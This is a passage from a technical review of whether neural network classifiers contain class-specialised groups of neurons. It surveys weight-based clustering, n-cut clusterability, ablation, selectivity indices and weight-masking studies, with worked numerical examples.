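Most methods for finding communities in a graph look for sets of nodes with many connections among themselves. They don't suit a single layer, because neurons in the same layer aren't connected to one another. *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2017) instead groups neurons that connect to the same neurons in the layers below and above. These communities resemble assemblies, but they depend on incoming weights as well as outgoing ones, and they don't depend on activity.

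The method first turns weights into yes-or-no connections, keeping those whose absolute value reaches a threshold. It then assumes that each neuron belongs to one of several communities. Community $c$ has a share $\pi_c$ of the neurons, a probability $\tau_{c,i}$ that a connection into it comes from neuron $i$ below, and a probability $\tau'_{c,j}$ that a connection out of it goes to neuron $j$ above. The probability that neuron $k$ belongs to community $c$ is then

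$$q_{k,c} \propto \pi_c \prod_i \tau_{c,i}^{A_{ik}} \prod_j (\tau'_{c,j})^{B_{kj}}$$

where $A_{ik}$ and $B_{kj}$ are 1 for a connection and 0 otherwise. The algorithm starts from random values and alternates between calculating these memberships and re-estimating the shares and probabilities from them.

Suppose two communities are equally large. In the first, 80% of outgoing connections go to the digit 4 and 10% each to 7 and 9. In the second, 10% go to 4 and 45% each to 7 and 9. If we ignore incoming connections, a neuron whose only strong connection goes to 4 belongs to the first community with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%.

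To test the method on a case with a known answer, Watanabe and colleagues built three separate networks, each with 15 neurons per layer, and generated data from each. They then trained one network with 45 neurons per layer on the merged data. The method divided the trained network into three parts that matched the originals. When they added links between the three original networks, the method recovered the parts almost correctly with up to seven links, but failed with eight or more.

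This shows that training can reproduce a division in the data and that the method can find it. Recognising digits is a different kind of problem, because all ten classes depend on the same pixels. Watanabe and colleagues also trained with an ℓ1 penalty, which pushes networks toward sparse connections. On the artificial data, networks that divided more cleanly tended to make smaller errors on new data, with correlations as strong as −0.61. On statistics about Japanese municipalities, which had no built-in division, the correlation was −0.03.

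A follow-up measured what each community does. In Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks*, the method also keeps positive and negative connections apart, which BEAN's correlation does not. To measure a community's effect on an output, they replaced the activation of each of its neurons with that neuron's average over the training data and recorded how far the output moved:

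$$v^{\text{out}}_{cj} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} (y_{sj} - z_{sj})^2}$$

Here $y_{sj}$ is output $j$ on input $s$ before the replacement and $z_{sj}$ is the same output afterwards. They measured the effect of an input on a community in the same way, by fixing that input at its average. For the logits of a classifier with one hidden layer, $v^{\text{out}}$ would be the standard deviation of the community's contribution, so it would be zero for a community that added 3 to a logit on every image.

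Neither paper used digits. The closest test used small drawings in ten classes, such as hearts, arrows and crosses. In the last hidden layer, one community mainly helped recognise ribbons and another rectangles, while a third contributed to rectangles, hearts, crosses and diamonds. Communities in the layer below responded to particular areas of the image and usually served several classes. Watanabe and colleagues noted that several communities in a layer often had similar inputs or effects, which made their roles hard to interpret. So a network can contain some class specialists among shared groups. But the experiment had no null comparison, and random groups might have produced a similar mixture.

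### Cutting a network into clusters

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) added the missing comparison. They treated a whole network as a weighted graph, with a node for every neuron, pixel and output. The strength of each connection is the absolute value of its weight. Clusters usually span several layers, since all connections run between layers.

To score a division into clusters $X_1, \dots, X_k$, they used the normalised cut, or n-cut:

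$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{l=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_l, \bar X_l)}{\text{vol}(X_l)}$$

The numerator is the total strength of the connections that leave cluster $X_l$. The denominator is the cluster's volume, the sum of its nodes' degrees, where a node's degree is the total strength of its connections. A low n-cut means little of each cluster's connection strength leads outside. Dividing by volume keeps the score from favouring tiny clusters that have few outside connections only because they have few connections overall.

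In a small example, four hidden neurons connect to the outputs for 4 and 9. Neurons A and B have weights of 2 toward the 4 and 0.5 toward the 9, and C and D have the reverse. Each hidden neuron has a degree of 2.5 and each output a degree of 5. If A and B form a cluster with the output for 4, and C and D with the output for 9, each cluster has a volume of 10. Four connections of strength 0.5 run between the clusters, so the n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. If B and C swap clusters, the total strength between the clusters rises from 2 to 5 and the n-cut rises to 1.0.

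A large network has far too many possible divisions to try them all. Spectral clustering finds a good one approximately:

1. Put the connection strengths in a matrix $A$ and the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, and form the Laplacian $L = D - A$.
2. Solve $Lu = \lambda Du$ and keep the $k$ solutions $u$ with the smallest $\lambda$. Each solution gives every node a number.
3. Treat a node's $k$ numbers as coordinates.
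4. Run k-means on these points.

This works because $u^\top L u = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}(u_i - u_j)^2$, so a solution with a small $\lambda$ assigns strongly connected nodes similar numbers. The expression has the same form as the penalty of Tong and colleagues, but here the connections are fixed and the algorithm solves for the numbers. In the example, the first solution assigns all six nodes the same number, so it does not divide them. The second, with $\lambda = 0.4$, assigns +1 to A, B and the output for 4, and −1 to the other three nodes, which is the better of the two divisions above.

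### How many networks beat their shuffled weights

Filan and colleagues divided each network into 12 clusters. They then shuffled the weights within each layer, clustered the shuffled network, and repeated this 50 times. A network with randomly arranged weights would cluster better than all 50 shuffled versions about 2% of the time.

They trained dense networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, small convolutional networks, and larger convolutional networks of a type called VGG. They measured each network before and after pruning, which removes the smallest weights, in this case until 90% are gone. The table shows how many of five networks beat all 50 shuffles, before and after pruning:

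| Network and data | No regulariser | Dropout | ℓ1 penalty | ℓ2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, MNIST | 5, then 5 | 5, then 5 | 0, then 0 | 1, then 3 |
| Dense, Fashion-MNIST | 5, then 5 | 5, then 5 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 3 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 5, then 0 |
| Small convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 1, then 0 | 2, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 5, then 0 |
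| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 5 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 |

Dense networks trained without a penalty on their weights clustered better than their shuffled versions every time, so ordinary training arranges the weights of dense networks into clusters. This result doesn't reliably hold for convolutional networks. Filan and colleagues also tested six published networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and these clustered better than at least 99 of 100 shuffled versions. For dense networks, the choice of 12 clusters mattered little. Pruned networks gave similar results with 4, 7 or 10 clusters, but with two clusters, none of them clustered better than their shuffled versions.

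The clusters are far from separate, however. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of a cluster's connection strength that goes to neurons outside it. In unpruned dense networks trained on MNIST without a regulariser, the n-cut was 10.02, compared with an average of 10.17 for the shuffles. About 83.5% of connection strength therefore left the cluster, compared with 84.7% after shuffling, which is a consistent but very small difference.

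Pruning reduced the n-cut to 8.88, but it also reduced the shuffles' n-cut to 9.18, so most of the improvement comes from having fewer connections and the rest from how the remaining weights are arranged. Dropout had a larger effect. With both dropout and pruning, the n-cut was 8.35, compared with 9.25 for the shuffles. This means about 70% of connection strength left the cluster, instead of 77%.

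Networks trained with an ℓ1 penalty were instead less clusterable than their shuffles. After pruning, those trained on MNIST had an n-cut of 10.06, while their shuffles averaged 2.72. This may be because randomly scattering the few surviving weights breaks the graph into small pieces that are easy to separate, whereas training keeps those weights connected. Small disconnected pieces also appeared in some networks trained with an ℓ2 penalty, giving n-cuts near zero. Filan and colleagues judged these values misleading and retrained the networks until the n-cut was clearly above zero, so the ℓ2 counts exclude these cases.

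### Clusters without meaningful classes

A network that beats its shuffles has some arrangement in its weights, but that arrangement need not follow the classes. Filan and colleagues trained dense networks on 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels. Without dropout, all ten networks memorised the labels, and after pruning all ten beat their shuffles, with an average n-cut of 8.75 compared with 9.15, a slightly larger gap than for real digits. The images in each class had nothing in common except their label, so these clusters cannot reflect visual features shared by a class. When the networks had 60,000 random images, too many for them to memorise, none beat its shuffles. The clusters therefore seem to come from fitting the data, whatever the data are, and not from the training steps alone.

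A test with mixed data also gave evidence against the idea that clusters specialise in different kinds of input. Filan and colleagues trained networks on digits together with pictures of vertical lines. They expected that if parts of the network specialised in one kind of picture, the n-cuts would be lower than for networks trained on either set alone. The n-cuts fell between the values for the two separate sets. They caution that the line pictures are artificial, so the result may not generalise.

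Separate calculations seem to matter more for clusterability than separate classes. Filan and colleagues squeezed two digits side by side into one image and trained dense networks to give the last digit of their sum. All five networks were more clusterable than versions with shuffled weights, both before and after pruning. When both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it, this was true of two of the five networks before pruning and three after. In the addition task, a network can process the two halves separately before combining the results.

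Like BEAN's correlation, the graph ignores the signs of weights. In the six-node example, if B's weight toward the 4 changes from 2 to −2, the n-cut stays at 0.4, even though B now counts against the 4.

The n-cut also depends on the scale of each neuron's weights, which is arbitrary. If the outgoing weights of A and B are multiplied by ten and their incoming weights and biases are divided by ten, the n-cut for the same division of the small graph rises from 0.4 to about 0.70. The graph leaves out the incoming weights. Filan and colleagues normalised the weights when they trained networks to be clusterable, but measured ordinary dense networks on their raw weights.

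### Removing clusters and random groups

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether such clusters do anything distinctive. They built a graph of each network from either its weights or the correlations between its neurons' activity, divided the graph by spectral clustering, and split each cluster into groups by layer. They compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

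They called a group important if removing it reduced accuracy more than removing random groups did, and coherent if its neurons worked together on some feature of the input. One of their tests of coherence is directly relevant to class specialists. They removed a group, measured the drop in accuracy for each class, and subtracted the smallest drop from the largest. The difference should be large for a group that serves only the digit 4, because removing it should hurt accuracy on 4s and little else.

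They summarised each comparison in two ways. The Fisher statistic shows whether unusually many groups rank near the top among their random counterparts. It averages $-\log p$ over the groups, where $p$ is a group's rank as a fraction, close to 0 for the most important or coherent. Random ranks would give about 0.98. The effect measure shows how a typical group compares in size of effect. It averages $2x/(x+\mu)$, where $x$ is the group's result and $\mu$ the mean of its random counterparts, so a value above 1 favours the clusters. These were the results for clusters from the weights of whole networks:

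| Network | Accuracy drop: Fisher | Accuracy drop: effect | Class range: Fisher | Class range: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 2.12 | 0.41 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.13 | 0.96 |

The clusters were disproportionately likely to be important, but in three of these five networks the typical cluster was less important than a random group. Both can be true. If half the clusters ranked first among 20 and the other half ranked last, the Fisher statistic would be about 1.86, even though the clusters were no more important than random groups on average. Clustering therefore helps to find groups worth examining, but the fact that a particular group is a cluster is weak evidence of how important it is.

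The class ranges are evidence against reading the clusters as digit specialists. In the dense MNIST networks, an effect of 0.70 corresponds to a range roughly half that of random groups, meaning that removing a cluster spread the damage more evenly over the digits than removing random neurons did. Removing a cluster also reduced accuracy more than average, so the smaller range wasn't simply due to the clusters doing less. The VGGs trained on CIFAR-10 are a partial exception, because their Fisher statistic of 2.12 suggests that a minority of clusters mattered unusually much for particular classes. Hod and colleagues concluded that their clusters were coherent with respect to features of the input, but not with respect to class.

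Some of the evidence that groups respond to particular input features comes from a test in which the researchers generated an image to excite each group as strongly as possible. A single image could usually excite a cluster more than a random group, though in the dense MNIST networks the advantage was at most a few per cent. For networks trained to add two digits shown side by side, the researchers also mapped which pixels were associated with activity in the first layer. Almost all clusters in that layer responded mainly to one half of the image. A group can therefore have a clear role that is unrelated to any particular class.

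These results do not rule out digit specialists in the last hidden layer. Hod and colleagues pooled groups from all the layers they clustered, and in the dense networks only the last of four hidden layers connects directly to the logits. Averaging across layers could therefore have hidden class-specific groups near the output. In the convolutional networks, they left out the dense layers.

Clusters might also consist largely of neurons that do the same thing. Hod and colleagues argue against this by comparing VGGs trained with and without dropout and weight decay, since dropout encourages such redundancy. For the networks trained without these regularisers, their tables give the same results for the removal tests as for the image tests, probably because of a copying error, so this comparison is weak evidence.

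### Neurons that respond alike and neurons that act alike

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested whether the two signs of an assembly, similar activity and similar effects on the output, identify the same groups of neurons. They trained 270 dense networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and varied weight decay, an ℓ1 penalty and dropout. They discarded 21 networks with less than 80% accuracy, which left 249.

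Their "upstream" measures call two neurons similar if they respond alike to inputs. One is the absolute covariance of their activations over the test images, and another compares how sensitive they are to each pixel. Their "downstream" measures compare how the neurons affect the output. One of these, output sensitivity, has a simple form in the last hidden layer, where a small change in neuron $i$ changes the logit for class $c$ by $w_{ic}$ times that amount:

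$$S_{ij} = \left|\sum_c w_{ic}\,w_{jc}\right|$$

Downstream similarity in this layer is thus similarity of outgoing weights, except that the absolute value also counts exactly opposed neurons as similar.

The other downstream measure uses second derivatives of the loss. In the last hidden layer, these are the covariance of the two neurons' outgoing weights over the classes, with each class weighted by its predicted probability:

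$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j} = \sum_c p_c\,w_{ic}\,w_{jc} - \Big(\sum_c p_c\,w_{ic}\Big)\Big(\sum_c p_c\,w_{jc}\Big)$$

Adding a constant to all of a neuron's outgoing weights leaves this value unchanged, so the measure centres the weights automatically. The value is close to zero on images that the network classifies with near certainty, so the measure depends mostly on the uncertain images.

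Lange and colleagues used each measure, with and without normalisation, to divide every hidden layer into groups. They chose the division with the highest modularity score, which is the share of similarity that falls within groups minus the share expected by chance. They compared the resulting groupings on a scale from 0 to 1. The downstream measures produced largely similar groupings, as did the upstream ones on average, but there was "little agreement" between the two families. Their groupings were only slightly more similar in trained networks than in 500 untrained ones.

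Even the upstream measures agreed little with one another when regularisation was weak, which suggests that weakly regularised networks have no single clear grouping by activity. The number of groups also didn't match the number of digit classes. Layers of 64 neurons rarely divided into more than six groups, and untrained networks had about as many.

Dropout raised the modularity score more than the other regularisers, without adding many groups. Lange and colleagues concluded that dropout makes neurons within a group behave like near-copies, perhaps so that one can replace another that is switched off. This could also explain why dropout made the dense networks of Filan and colleagues more clusterable.

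In ordinary networks, then, similarities in activity seem too weak or too changeable for shared updates to produce matching groups. Strong ℓ1 penalties made upstream measures agree moderately with the unnormalised downstream measures. BEAN affects weights similarly, so the match between weights and activity in Gao and colleagues' networks may not occur in ordinary ones.

Outgoing weights are therefore a poor guide to which neurons fire together, even in the last hidden layer. In earlier layers, a cluster in the weights also doesn't determine which classes the group supports, because that depends on the signs of the weights and on the activity of the neurons between the group and the output.

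## Evidence from activity and from switching neurons off

Researchers have looked for class specialists more directly by recording how strongly neurons fire for each class and by switching neurons off to see how much accuracy drops. Their results seemed contradictory at first because some studies measured accuracy over all classes and others measured it for each class separately.

### The class selectivity index

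The usual summary of a neuron's activity is the class selectivity index, which Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted from neuroscience. One averages the neuron's activation over the test images of each class. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest of these averages and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is the average over all the other classes, the index is

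$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

A neuron with a mean activity of 3.0 on 4s and 0.5 on every other digit has an index of 2.5 / 3.5, or about 0.71. The index is 0 for a neuron that is equally active on all digits and 1 for a neuron that is active on only one. Doubling all of a neuron's activations doesn't change the index, which is useful because the scale of a ReLU neuron is arbitrary.

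A neuron can have a high index without preferring a single class. Suppose a neuron fires at 3.0 on both 4s and 9s and never on anything else. Its average over the nine digits other than 4 is 3.0 / 9, or 0.33, so its index is 0.80, which is higher than that of the neuron that prefers only the 4. In general, a neuron that fires equally for $k$ of $C$ classes and never for the rest scores $(C-k)/(C+k-2)$. A neuron that responds this way to 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would score about 0.91.

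The index also doesn't show when a neuron works by lowering a class's score. A neuron that fires at 3.0 on every digit except 4, and has a strong negative weight toward 4, stops the network from classifying other digits as 4s, yet its index is only 0.06. Another neuron might fire only on 9s and have a single nonzero weight, a negative one toward 4. Its index is 1 and its favourite digit is 9, but it helps classify 9s only by ruling out 4. Because the index ignores outgoing weights, it can't distinguish this neuron from one that directly raises the score for 9.

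Constant background activity lowers the index even when it has no effect on the network's output. Suppose the neuron with averages of 3.0 and 0.5 is in the last hidden layer and its activation never falls below 0.5. Lowering its bias by 0.5 and adding 0.5 times its outgoing weights to the class biases leaves every logit unchanged but raises the index from 0.71 to 1.

Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron with a little information about every class would score low, so they repeated their tests with mutual information, which measures how much knowing a neuron's activity reduces uncertainty about the class. They found similar results.

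### Overall accuracy and accuracy by class

Morcos and colleagues used the index to test whether selective neurons matter more than others. They studied a network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet. In the convolutional networks, they treated the outputs of one filter at all image positions as a single neuron. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how much the loss on test images changed.

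Morcos and colleagues then ranked the neurons by selectivity and by how much damage removing each one did, and compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The correlation was 0.095 on MNIST, where many highly selective neurons had almost no effect when removed. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing a more selective neuron tended to do less damage. This negative relation came mostly from early layers, and later layers showed no relation. They concluded that methods that explain a network through its most selective neurons may be misleading.

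Overall loss and accuracy are poor measures for finding specialists. If removing a neuron cuts accuracy on 4s from 99% to 49%, accuracy over ten equally common digits falls by 5 points, just as it would if accuracy on every digit fell by 5 points. With 1,000 equally common classes, the same 50-point drop in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.05 points.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) therefore measured the damage separately for each class in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One neuron in an AlexNet trained on Places responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a neuron that responded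 to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 percentage points.

For more than half the neurons in the last convolutional layer of that AlexNet, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, while overall accuracy fell by less than 1 point. Zhou and colleagues also reproduced the earlier finding that removing selective neurons does less damage overall. But the more selective a neuron was, the more its removal lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class.

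Looking only at the worst-hit of 365 classes can overstate how specialized a neuron is. Zhou and colleagues had 200 test images per class, so a few classes would lose several correct answers after almost any disturbance. As a check, they rotated the layer's activations at random so that each new axis mixed all the neurons, removed one axis, and rotated the activations back. Removing a neuron hurt its worst-hit class more than removing a random axis did, so the concentration of damage is partly a property of the neurons themselves.

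A neuron's activity only moderately predicts which class depends on it most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on neurons from three AlexNets to predict, from a neuron's selectivity for each of the 365 classes, the class whose accuracy would fall most if the neuron were switched off. On two other AlexNets, it was right for 38% of neurons, compared with about 0.3% for a uniform guess. Labels based on activity would therefore be far better than chance but still wrong for most neurons, though some of the errors may be confusions between similar scenes.

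Zhou and colleagues also removed sets of neurons, building each set one neuron at a time by adding the neuron whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Removing five neurons lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 percentage points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random sets made almost no difference. The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because they chose the neurons for the damage their removal did and do not describe using separate images to measure that damage afterwards. The experiment shows that a few neurons can matter a great deal for one class, but they did not examine whether those neurons have similar weights or fire together.

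### What removing a group has to show

The claim that a group of neurons specialises in the digit 4 is sound only if removing the group lowers accuracy on 4s and barely changes accuracy on the other digits. The drop on 4s should also be larger, and the drop on other digits smaller, than when random groups of the same size are removed from the same layer.

Suppose removing 50 of 500 neurons lowers accuracy on 4s from 98% to 60%, and accuracy on the other digits by 1 point on average. Researchers then remove 999 random groups of 50, one group at a time. If none of these removals lowers accuracy on 4s as much while sparing the other digits, a random group would match the original result only about once in a thousand tries. By this standard, the removals by Gao and colleagues meet the first two requirements but lack a comparison with random groups. Hod and colleagues made that comparison and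 found that their clusters did not meet the second requirement.

Random groups are necessary partly because random damage doesn't affect all digits equally. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (*Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, 2020) trained a network with three convolutional layers and two dense layers of 512 neurons on MNIST, reaching 99.0% accuracy. They then switched off a random half of the neurons in one layer at a time, with 100 random selections. Recognition of 7s worsened most and recognition of 3s least, although the two digits were equally easy to separate in a map of the original images. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the network uses more of its capacity for the 7, or that it represents the 3 more redundantly.

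A group whose removal lowers accuracy on 7s more than on 3s may therefore have no special connection with 7s. To be evidence of specialization, the drop on 7s has to be larger than the drop on 7s after removing randomly chosen neurons, and the same applies to every other digit.

The random groups should also be about as active as the group under test. In a network where many neurons never fire, a random group may consist largely of inactive neurons, and switching off almost any group of active neurons would do more damage. Drawing only from active neurons, or matching the groups on total activation, avoids this problem. It also helps to choose the groups with one set of images and test them with another, because otherwise the choice may reflect chance features of the test images.

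### Raising and lowering selectivity during training

Ablation tests a network that learned with all its neurons in place. It can't show whether the network needed to develop selective neurons to begin with. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding selectivity to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} - \alpha\,\overline{SI}$$

Here $\overline{SI}$ is the selectivity index averaged over the neurons in each convolutional layer and then over the layers. A negative $\alpha$ discourages selective neurons, and a positive one encourages them. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks for each setting.

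Discouraging selectivity did little harm to accuracy. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 had no effect on test accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20, almost to zero, changed accuracy by only about 2%. A ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, gained over 2% in accuracy from lower selectivity. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy in every network, even when selectivity increased only slightly.

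A group of neurons can be selective even if each neuron in it has low selectivity. For example, if one neuron fires at 3.0 on 4s and 2.0 on every other digit, and another fires at 2.0 on every digit, their selectivity indices are 0.20 and 0. But the first minus the second is 1.0 on 4s and 0 on other digits, so the difference has an index of 1. The next layer can compute this difference by giving the second neuron a negative weight. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the weighted sums of neurons with the highest selectivity. These sums also became less selective under the penalty, so selectivity had not simply moved from single neurons to groups.

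This seems to conflict with BEAN, which produces neurons that fire mainly for one digit without making the network less accurate. The results may differ because Gao and colleagues applied their penalty to dense layers near the outputs, while Leavitt and Morcos applied theirs to convolutional layers and left out the output layer, which has to be selective in any classifier. The two penalties also differ, since BEAN's doesn't increase selectivity directly.

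Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed class selectivity in 50-layer networks throughout training on ImageNet and found that it did depend on depth. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training images. It fell over the next few passes in the early and intermediate parts of the network but stayed high in the last part. Discouraging selectivity from the start made training less successful, whereas discouraging it from the fifth pass onward had little effect. They conclude that selective neurons in the early and intermediate layers of a trained network are mostly left over from the first phase of training.

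In the early and intermediate parts of the network, removing neurons in order of selectivity, most selective first, did less damage than removing them in random order. In the last part, it did more damage throughout training. This supports looking for class specialists close to the outputs.

Morcos and colleagues had found no such relation in later layers, but they removed neurons one at a time, while Ranadive and colleagues removed them cumulatively. Leavitt and Morcos describe the same discrepancy in a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues, where selectivity seemed useful only when neurons were removed cumulatively rather than one at a time. Redundancy among the selective neurons probably explains the difference.

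Selectivity may also affect how well a network handles altered images. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) cites a follow-up in which lower selectivity made networks more robust to naturalistic corruptions, and suggests that selectivity in single neurons may be a red herring. According to Ranadive and colleagues, the same follow-up found that higher selectivity protected networks against adversarial attacks, small changes to an image designed to cause errors.

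### Active, selective and important neurons

A neuron can be highly active for a class without being selective for it. One that averages 10 on 4s and 8 on every other digit has a selectivity index of 0.11, while one that averages 1 on 4s and 0 on every other digit has an index of 1. Ranking the two by activity would therefore reverse their order by selectivity.

Meyes and colleagues observed this difference in a network of the same design trained on Fashion-MNIST. They placed all its neurons on a two-dimensional map, with neurons that responded similarly to the test images close together. For both trousers and pullovers, the neurons most selective for the class formed different clusters from those most active for it. The comparison is a little uneven because they measured activity on a single example image and selectivity on the whole test set, and a neuron that is selective for trousers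 in general may respond weakly to a particular pair.

The number of specialists also differed between classes, with more than twice as many neurons most selective for trousers as for pullovers. Meyes and colleagues applied the same kind of index to ablation, using the change in a class's accuracy instead of its mean activity. By this measure, almost three times as many neurons mattered most for trousers as for pullovers. In this network, easily separated classes tended to have more selective neurons, but with only ten classes the evidence is weak (correlation 0.61, p = 0.06). The network trained on digits showed no clear relation (correlation 0.28).

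It is therefore a poor default to assume that each class has its own group of neurons and that the groups are equal in size. An earlier paper from the same line of work, *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), also found that some neurons mattered for most classes, some for particular classes, and some for none.

### Finding the weights that one class needs

Researchers can also start from a class and search for the parts of the network it depends on. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) did this for individual weights. They argue that two classes can share a neuron but use different weights into or out of it, so removing whole neurons can hide this difference.

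Their method begins with a trained network whose weights no longer change. Each weight $w_i$ receives an adjustable number $l_i$, which sets the probability of keeping that weight:

$$P(\text{keep } w_i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-l_i}}$$

The probabilities start at 0.9. At each step, the method draws a random on-or-off mask from them, runs the network with the weights that remain, and adjusts the numbers $l_i$ to lower

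$$\text{task loss} + \alpha \sum_i l_i$$

The second term penalizes keeping a weight, so training tends to keep only weights that help with the task. An on-or-off choice has no useful gradient, so the method treats it as a smooth function when calculating the adjustments. At the end, it keeps every weight whose probability exceeds 0.5. Csordás and colleagues set $\alpha$ by raising it until accuracy on the full task began to fall, then lowering it slightly.

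To find the weights that only one class needs, they first trained a control mask on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, then another mask on nine classes, leaving out airplanes, for example. Weights useful only for recognizing airplanes no longer reduced the loss, so the penalty removed them. They reused the control mask for the output layer because the method could otherwise have disconnected the airplane output directly.

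When they tested the network on data that included airplanes again, its accuracy on airplanes had fallen sharply. Across the ten classes, the drop was 40% to 60% in a small convolutional network and reached almost 100% in one with 110 layers. The other classes lost little accuracy. This meets the requirements that removal should harm one class and spare the rest. The effect occurs below the output layer, where the architecture doesn't assign weights to classes.

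When the weights for airplanes were removed, the network misclassified airplanes as birds or ships, which often appear against a similar blue background. Trucks and cars were also closely related, as were cats and dogs, and removing the weights for one of these two animals improved accuracy on the other. Without a class's own weights, the network seems to rely on features that the class shares with others. A similar test on digits could show whether a network without its weights for the 4 classifies 4s as 9s, as it might if it used the same vertical-stroke detector for both digits.

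The method may overstate how exclusive these weights are. When the mask is trained without airplane images, the network still has an airplane output, and any probability it assigns to "airplane" on images of the other nine classes increases the loss. Training can therefore favour removing weights that raise the airplane logit, even if they help the other classes a little. The method would then suppress the airplane class as well as remove weights that are no longer useful.

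Csordás and colleagues compared each result with the control mask, which shows that masking alone doesn't cause the damage. They did not describe removing an equal number of random weights, so the third requirement remains open. Their sets of weights also need not correspond to assemblies, because a class could depend on a few incoming weights of many neurons that have neither similar outgoing weights nor similar activity.

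### Scoring neurons for and against a digit

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, proposed a measure that can be positive or negative, so it can register evidence against a class. It treats a neuron's activity as a reason to revise one's beliefs about which image the network is seeing. At first all images in a sample are equally likely. One then multiplies the probability of each image by $e^{h}$, where $h$ is the neuron's activation on that image, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The strength of the neuron as a reason for the digit 4 is half the logarithm of the factor by which the odds of a 4 have changed. When all images start out equally likely, this simplifies to

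$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\text{average of } e^{h} \text{ over the 4s}}{\text{average of } e^{h} \text{ over all other images}}$$

For a neuron that fires at exactly 3.0 on every 4 and 0.5 on every other image, the strength is half of 2.5, or 1.25. The following invented neurons show how this measure differs from the selectivity index, assuming that all ten digits are equally common:

| Activity of the neuron | Selectivity index | Strength for the digit 4 |
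|---|---|---|
| 3.0 on 4s, 0.5 on other digits | 0.71 | 1.25 |
| 6.0 on 4s, 1.0 on other digits | 0.71 | 2.50 |
| 3.0 on 4s and 9s, 0 on other digits | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 0 on 4s, 3.0 on other digits | 0.06 | −1.50 |
| 10 on one 4 in a hundred, 0 on all other images | 1.00 | 2.70 |

The strength ranks the two-digit neuron below the first one and identifies the neuron that fires on everything except 4s. But it depends on the arbitrary scale of each neuron, as the second row shows. The exponential also gives so much weight to large activations that a neuron that is inactive on 99% of 4s gets the highest score. Like the selectivity index, the strength leaves out the outgoing weights, so a neuron with a negative score fires less on 4s than on other digits but may not lower the logit for 4.

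Hornischer and Leitgeb score a group by adding up its members' activations on each image and applying the same formula to the sum. If neuron A fires at 1.0 on 4s and 7s, and neuron B fires at 1.0 on 4s and 9s, each has a strength of about 0.41 for the digit 4. Their strength as a group is 0.84, slightly more than the sum of their separate strengths.

Hornischer and Leitgeb tested the scores on a version of LeNet, which they trained on MNIST to over 99% accuracy. They calculated the strengths from 1,024 test images and then changed the activity of 20 of the 128 neurons in the last hidden layer. In one test, they changed the 20 neurons that counted most strongly against the digit shown. They replaced each neuron's value before the ReLU, $a$, with $m - 3a$, where $m$ is its average, so a neuron with an average of −1 and a value of −2 would go to 5. For every digit except 1, this changed the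 network's answer on every image.

This is weak evidence for the scores, since any large disturbance might change the answer, and nine of the ten possible answers counted as a success. In a harder test, Hornischer and Leitgeb took images of other digits and tried to make the network predict one particular digit. They changed the 20 neurons that counted most strongly for that target, this time to $m - 5a$. This worked about 60% of the time for every digit except 3, 4 and 9. A random wrong answer would match the target about one time in nine.

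"Weak Parameter Sharing and Modularity" reports no comparison with 20 random neurons in either test. The interventions show that forcing the neurons to unusual values can change the answer, but not that the network relies on them at their normal values. Because these neurons connect directly to the logits, one could calculate how much each contributed to the change and check whether the strengths agree with the outgoing weights.

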